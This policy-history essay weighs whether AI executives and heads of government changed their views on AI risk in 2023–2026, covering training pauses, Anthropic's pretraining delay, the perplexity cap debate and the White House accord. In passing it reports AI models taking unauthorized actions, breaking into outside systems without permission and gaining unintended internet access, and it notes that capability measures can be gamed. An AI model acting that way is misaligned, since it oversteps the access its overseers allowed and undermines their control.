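Amodei feared AI before 2026. He had worked on its risks since 2016, and in May 2023 he and Altman signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

Amodei's view of slowing down changed. In January 2026, he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that if companies in democracies stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries would keep going. He allowed that democracies could build more carefully if export controls gave them a longer lead. In an earlier interview, he had called a pause "just not possible" and said that even small steps toward one faced opposition backed by trillions of dollars of capital.

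Anthropic's position began to change in June, when its co-founder Jack Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz (2026) reports that Clark compared AI to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, Amodei wrote that his earlier requests to government had not been enough, but had felt like all that was possible.

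In September Amodei said a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn from. He compared studying their alignment to trying to understand human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". The models of 2026 were worth studying, he said, so extra time had become valuable. On this account, he applied the same reasoning to new facts. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't explain why he was more hopeful about slowing down in September than in January. In January the models were already far stronger than in 2023, and his main objection was China. The remark from June suggests another explanation, that he asked for stronger restraint once it seemed politically possible.

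Amodei changed his mind less than the headlines implied. He had long believed in the danger of AI, and in 2026 he came to believe that slowing down could help. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Reagan's change was similar. By 1983 he had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but his view of Soviet fear was new.

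Altman's past statements are harder to read as a single change of mind. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in a post for OpenAI that the leading AI projects could agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. Two years later Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was close to his 2023 position again.

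Altman's statements followed the politics so closely that they are weak evidence of his beliefs. Congress was keen on AI regulation in 2023, the White House was hostile to it in 2025, and public alarm was rising in September 2026. Altman may have been worried the whole time and spoken up when it was safe.

Musk has been the most consistent in what he says. He suggested in 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* quotes the letter's demand that any pause be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. His support in September 2026 therefore reflected a belief he already held, which had never stopped him from building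 the technology.

### What stopped, and what came out afterwards

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning, both on unreleased models | Several weeks for the training, most of which had resumed by 1 September | Three incidents of its own |
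| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident |

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) gives the details of Anthropic's summer pause, and OpenAI described its September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The first three pauses all followed an accident. They do not necessarily show a change of mind, because a chief executive with no interest in slowing AI might have ordered the same repairs.

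Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining is better evidence of conviction. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had decided its next generation of models needed better security and alignment "than we had at that time". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that he was willing to postpone pretraining further. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about half of Raschka's estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models.

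The actual loss may be smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning during the delay and could later make up some of the lost time with extra computing power. It also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month the delay began, so customers had new models then and will feel the effect of the delay in 2027, if at all.

Amodei announced two other forms of restraint. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is short, but it is the only one of the measures aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

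OpenAI kept Altman's promise about outside evaluators. It announced agreements with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and three other groups. A month earlier, on 15 October, Anthropic had announced that six people from METR had employee-like access. Anthropic said it could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. OpenAI's terms are somewhat more restrictive, because it can also ask the groups to delay publication.

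OpenAI did not appear to be slowing down. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that this model, with its safeguards off and nobody defending the target, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. OpenAI had also said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman was supporting an essay that gave AI's growing ability to build better AI as its first reason for slowing down, while his company was working to increase that ability.

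For Musk there is even less to go on, because no comparable pause at SpaceX's AI business had become public by early December.

### Marketing, regulation and pressure from staff

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A warning that AI could take over the internet also advertises AI's power. Amodei's essay gives this reading some support, because he wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

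A general slowdown would benefit whichever company is ahead, but a unilateral delay would not, so Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining is evidence against the simplest version of Karpf's argument. However, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic had already sold its shares to the public when Amodei revealed the delay. He would have risked more by announcing it before the sale.

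Other critics think the companies want to write their own rules. Vice President JD Vance found it odd that so many labs were "begging the government to regulate them" and said it felt like "a Trojan horse". In August the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Licences and audits do favour big companies, because they can afford the lawyers.

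Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. In November he responded that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. An industry seeking friendly regulation would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on these points but criticises his wider strategy. Amodei says that a company has more influence on others' practices when it is in the lead, though he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the added influence does not justify the acceleration, because Anthropic's standards are "still woefully inadequate" and it could set an example from second place.

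Staff pressure is the explanation that best fits the dates. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development. Amodei used the same phrase in the title of his essay. Fortune reports that some people in the industry saw the August pauses as a direct result of the letter. One was Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, who hoped that next time the companies would act before losing control of anything.

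Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry a few days before Amodei's essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

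A lab has to take its staff seriously, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023. Amodei's restraint was calculated if he acted to stop good researchers from leaving, and closer to conversion if their arguments convinced him. In the second case, the letter's signatories were go-betweens who saw the decision-makers at work every day, which Matthew Meselson never did with Nixon. Amodei named neither the letter nor the resignations among his reasons, though no chief executive would be eager to. The letter and the Hugging Face attack both date from July, so the timing doesn't establish which of them led him to change his position.

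### The proposal to limit capabilities

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Brockman, proposed that labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). To pass that limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and a higher limit would then apply. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

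The proposal develops the idea that both had endorsed in 2023, so it reflects another belief they already held. It was also useful competitively, because five days earlier Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should eventually hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and Altman had publicly disagreed.

Any such limit needs a unit of measurement. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage of N words, one at a time, and records the probability p that it gave to each word that actually came next. Then

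perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum allowed perplexity.

Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that any lab can calculate. It also falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, as Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit.

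Kaplan argued that a limit based on how well a model predicts ordinary text misses much of what makes the model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming or hacking without improving those predictions. A lab close to the limit would therefore shift effort to reinforcement learning, the kind of training that both companies had partly paused that summer. Arms control has had the same effect. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, and both superpowers kept adding warheads to their missiles.

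He also thought the measure was easy to game. For example, a lab that wanted to look less capable could make its model spread probability across more words. If the right word's probability fell from 50% to 25% but the word remained the model's first choice, perplexity would double from 2 to 4 while the model's answers stayed much the same.

These objections to the unit are serious, but Kaplan did not reject the idea of a limit. Publishing the figures was useful because two rivals can hardly agree on a limit until each knows the other's numbers. Still, nuclear negotiators could spend years arguing over what to count, and AI negotiators would have less time because models change every few months.

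### From belief to restraint

If Amodei had kept his January view on slowing down, Anthropic would still have fixed the problems behind its July incidents, and it would probably have let in some outside evaluators to reassure customers and regulators. It would have had less reason to postpone pretraining, since there was no incident to respond to. The six-week delay is therefore the only decision of 2026 that a change of belief seems to have helped cause, although anxious employees could have pushed a less convinced chief executive to do the same. OpenAI's pauses can be explained without a change of belief, since each followed an accident.

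Anthropic's rivals responded to the steps that required the least sacrifice. OpenAI matched Anthropic on evaluators and offered to negotiate limits, but by 5 December no other lab was known to have postponed a model to match Anthropic's delay. The Chinese labs had not slowed down either. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Alibaba launched its new flagship model later that month.

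It is too early to know whether these changes of position will last. Anthropic's delay is due to end in January 2027 at the earliest. If its security and alignment are not ready by then and a competitor has just released something better, Amodei will have to choose between keeping to his new standard and protecting his company's lead.

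## Heads of government who changed their position on AI

A head of government can try to impose rules on every AI company in the country, while Amodei can delay only Anthropic's models. Three have changed their public position on AI since 2023: Rishi Sunak in Britain, and Joe Biden and Donald Trump in the United States. As with the heads of AI companies, almost all the evidence comes from speeches, official papers and press reports.

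### Rishi Sunak before the 2023 summit

In March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers asked existing regulators to follow five broad principles and proposed neither a new regulator nor a new law. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in Downing Street. In a joint statement they listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two days later *The Guardian* reported that Sunak was racing to tighten the rules. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

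Sunak's tone had clearly changed, and several recent warnings may have contributed. Hinton had spoken out, an open letter had asked for a pause, and in April the technology investor Ian Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". Sunak didn't put Hogarth in charge of the government's new AI taskforce until June, so the appointment looks more like a result of the prime minister's interest than its cause.

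Sunak's policy changed less than his tone. In a speech on 26 October he said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also told people not to lose sleep over it and said Britain would not "rush to regulate", which was the position of the March white paper. At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks, as did the European Union. Several leading labs also agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute pre-release access, though some did later in 2024.

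Even without any fear of AI, he had reasons to host a summit. His party was far behind in the polls, and he wanted Britain to lead in something after it left the European Union.

Sunak lost the July 2024 election to Keir Starmer, whose party had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Starmer's government introduced no such law in its first year. It kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute, and it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. This is weak evidence of his beliefs, since someone worried about AI and someone enthusiastic about it could both have taken those jobs.

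### Joe Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, which opens with a rogue AI sinking a submarine, at Camp David one weekend. Reagan had watched *The Day After* there forty years earlier, and the parallel makes it easy to assume that a film influenced Biden too.

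The story came from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who saw the film with him and spoke on the record. Reed claimed less than many people who repeated the story. He said that if Biden was not already worried, the film gave him more to worry about. Reed mentioned other things that had alarmed the president, including fake pictures of him and his dog, and software that can copy a voice from three seconds of speech.

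*Dead Reckoning* cannot have converted Biden to concern about AI, because he had warned of its dangers before the film opened on 12 July 2023. The White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, and on 4 May 2023 Biden told the heads of four AI companies that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety promises from seven companies and said it was already preparing an executive order. Unless Biden saw the film in its first nine days, his officials had started on the order before he saw it.

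Biden went further than Sunak, because part of his order was compulsory. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any known model had used, and share the results of their safety tests. Biden was still warning about AI's risks in his farewell address in January 2025, but Trump revoked the order. The American AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both leaders' successors kept their country's body for testing models, perhaps because these bodies cost little and restrict nobody.

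### Trump in September 2026

In a Fox Business interview in February 2024, Trump said AI was maybe "the most dangerous thing out there", though he seemed most bothered by fake video of himself. Since returning to office, he has talked about AI mainly as a race with China.

When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, Trump rejected the idea at once. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted three dismissals in three days. On 13 September Trump told reporters he did not want to fall behind China. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" was working against AI and data centres.

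In the same post Trump boasted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad things. He gave no examples, but Scribner notes that the administration had stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. In June Trump had also signed an order that provides for secret government tests of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. So he objected to rules that would apply whoever was president, rather than to any control of AI companies, and preferred to rely on his own judgement.

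Ten days later, on 24 September, Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, where Mark Zuckerberg reportedly came up with the idea of an industry pledge. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea came from his conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who was sitting next to him. Trump was at the main table with Xi and Elon Musk, and the reporting does not support the popular version in which Zuckerberg pitched the idea to him over dinner. Zuckerberg afterwards discussed principles with Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft before the executives' next meeting with Trump. Huang helped to win over the other executives.

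### The accord of 29 September

The meeting was a White House lunch on 29 September. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump promised that morning, at the launch of a government chatbot, that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. By the evening he had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the name he now prefers for AI in general). The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI business also signed, as did Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

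The terms of the Frontier AI Safety Accord fit on one page. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the signatories as writing that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories also promised four layers of checks and set no dates until December.

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | Date added in December |
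|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | A plan by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have someone independent assess the same thing | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
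| Board committee | To receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

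Amodei had asked for promises to train models more slowly or to limit what they can do, but nobody made any. He signed the accord anyway and called it only "a start". Basu (2026) observed in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as if the work were done. Amodei and Sacks could both welcome the accord because it left open whether anything would follow.

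The accord also repeated some promises from July 2023, when Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller lab told Biden that they would have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. The 2026 accord added the board committee and an explicit promise to keep models from breaking into other people's systems, but Amazon and Microsoft had dropped out.

### From the task force to the December deadlines

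On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It had adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold 2026).

Trump's language softened in early November, around the midterm elections. Reuters, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026), quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Five weeks earlier he had refused to support any guardrails. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026), though he allowed that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. The two November remarks are compatible if he meant guardrails that companies build for themselves, which is roughly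 what he had signed in September.

On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and agreed the dates in the table. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement. The deadlines were set 65 days after the signatures, and they are lenient. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could comply fully by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything.

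Anthropic and OpenAI had even less to do, because both had already let in outside evaluators that autumn. If those arrangements count, the two companies have already met the requirements of the third layer. The deadlines could matter more for companies without such arrangements, if the task force is willing to embarrass any that miss a deadline.

Huang, who helped to negotiate Nvidia's commitment and signed it, had left his post at the company by the November talks. Nvidia still sent representatives to the December meeting, so its commitment has continued for at least a few weeks after he left.

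### What moved Trump?

Trump went from scorning guardrails to signing a safety accord in fifteen days. Someone may have persuaded him, or he may have been reacting to public opinion or the run of security incidents. He may also have found that the industry was offering something he could accept without giving anything up.

Persuasion has the least evidence behind it. If Zuckerberg was the go-between, he was an odd one, because he had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown. In that case he brought a text that companies could accept, and no reporter has described him warning the president about anything. The reports don't establish who first showed the text to Trump.

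Reports of Zuckerberg's role in the pledge also rely on anonymous sources. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) relied on a source familiar with the matter, and two others confirmed the account. Politico then cited five people familiar with the meeting, who called Zuckerberg the chief architect. Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text before the lunch. The two reports may share some sources, and a person close to Meta would have reason to exaggerate its role. Meta declined to comment to Politico. On the record, Zuckerberg said only that the leaders had drafted a list of principles together. The story is probably right in outline, because two news organisations reached it separately, but it explains where the pledge came from and not what Trump thought.

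Security incidents influenced the wording of the pledge. The promise about models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" follows disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as Mascellino notes. By September Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission. But the attack on Hugging Face was almost two months old when Trump called the critics a conspiracy, and Meta's disclosure and Anthropic's fourth case were also public. The incidents can explain why the companies wanted to promise something, but they can explain Trump's change of position only if he learned of something new between 14 and 29 September. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, but by then Zuckerberg had been working on the pledge for days.

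Public opinion fits the dates better. Trump's approval had fallen to a record low, and a Quinnipiac poll found that 74% of Americans lacked trust in AI executives and only 34% thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites both and argues that the president and the industry had tied their fortunes together so closely that neither could disown a failure. According to Trump, the executives at the same lunch agreed to calm local opposition to data centres by giving money to schools or helping to lower energy costs, which suggests that rogue models were not his only concern.

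Votes do not seem to be the whole reason, however. The task force set the deadlines a month after the 3 November election, when Trump had no election to win. The Democrats had just taken both houses of Congress, and *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts hearings and subpoenas on AI. The deadlines fall just before and just after the new Congress takes over in January 2027, which would help the administration if it wanted to argue that no law was necessary. This is a guess based on the timing, and ordinary bureaucratic slowness would produce the same dates.

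The simplest explanation is that the pledge suited the people who signed it. They wrote it themselves and accepted no penalties. Trump got a ceremony, which he compared to signing "a constitution", and could answer critics without asking Congress for anything. Nixon's 1969 decision was just as calculated, but he gave up a working arsenal, while Trump and the companies gave up nothing that anyone has identified. That makes the accord hard to count even as calculated restraint. This explanation doesn't quite account for the absence of Microsoft and Amazon, since a pledge that required so little should have suited them too.

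Trump's stated beliefs hardly changed over these three months. In September, October and December he left safety to the companies, overseen by a task force that answers to him. In mid-September he said he would not fall behind China, and in November he attached the same condition to guardrails. He could have signed the accord without changing his mind, because doing so contradicted nothing he had written on 14 September, except perhaps his boast that a clever president was a sufficient guardrail.

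### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi rejected the slowdown as well. On 14 September, the day of Trump's post, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering" about AI. Al Jazeera also reported, in *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), that just before the Washington dinner neither leader wanted the slowdown Amodei wanted.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced the results the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", due to meet next in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) confirms that both governments reported the channel, and adds that the summit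 produced no major breakthroughs.

The dialogue partly revived one from Biden's presidency, when American and Chinese officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Like the hotline of 1963, it could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds. Trump was unenthusiastic even about this. Four days after Xi left Washington, Trump said of cooperating with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

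The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and disagreed in public. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed on something important about military AI.

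| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Written down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Announced by the White House | Seventh item on the official list | Yes, by each government |
| Calling AI "super intelligence", September | The leaders agreed on it | Not on the list, which uses "AI" throughout | Only by the White House |
| General safeguards, November | Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed | AI should stay "always under human control" | No common text |
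| Military decisions, November | Bessent said humans must always be involved | Nothing in writing | No |

The entries on general safeguards come from Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

Without a text, it isn't clear what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI. Bessent gave two versions in one interview, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. If a general ordered an offensive and an AI system then picked each target by itself, that would break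 the first rule but satisfy the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Biden had secured a narrower written commitment from Xi on this subject. When they met in Lima in November 2024, the two leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. Bessent's version covers far more weapons, but he stated it on television, which makes it much easier for either side to forget.

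Both governments kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but also unresolved disputes over chips and export controls. Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

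Xi does not appear to have changed his mind. As early as October 2018 he told the Politburo that AI had to be safe, reliable and controllable, and that officials should study its risks. His government signed the Bletchley declaration five years later. Human control is an old theme of his, and it fits the ruling party's emphasis on control in other areas. He and Trump were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

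### Records that could settle the matter

The most useful records on Trump would date from 14 to 29 September: call logs, notes of his conversations with Johnson, Zuckerberg and Huang, and drafts of the accord showing any changes the White House made. If officials removed a stronger promise, that would be evidence against a change of heart. If Trump asked for one and the companies refused, he was more worried than he showed. Polling memos from the same fortnight would support the electoral explanation.

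Trump's intelligence briefings also matter, because the June order should have produced secret test results for the most capable models. The best evidence that he changed his mind would be a note showing that he saw a frightening result in late September and then gave different reasons in private from those he had given before. A note showing that he was equally worried in the spring would mean he already held this belief.

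As of September, the White House had not released its framework for reviewing frontier models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked to see it and argued that Congress needed it while writing its own rules. The framework would also show how much control Trump's officials wanted before anyone proposed an accord.

The interpreters' and note-takers' records from Washington and Shenzhen would show which of Bessent's two versions the leaders discussed in the talks with Xi, and whether Xi agreed to it or merely did not object. Chinese notes of such meetings rarely become public.

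Most of the relevant records will take a long time to become public. Under the Presidential Records Act, people can request a president's papers five years after he leaves office, but he can keep some of them, including confidential advice, closed for twelve. If Trump serves until January 2029, his papers will open to requests in 2034, and the advice he received may stay closed until 2041. Biden's papers open to requests in 2030. Britain normally releases government files after twenty years, so Sunak's from 2023 should appear in the mid-2040s.
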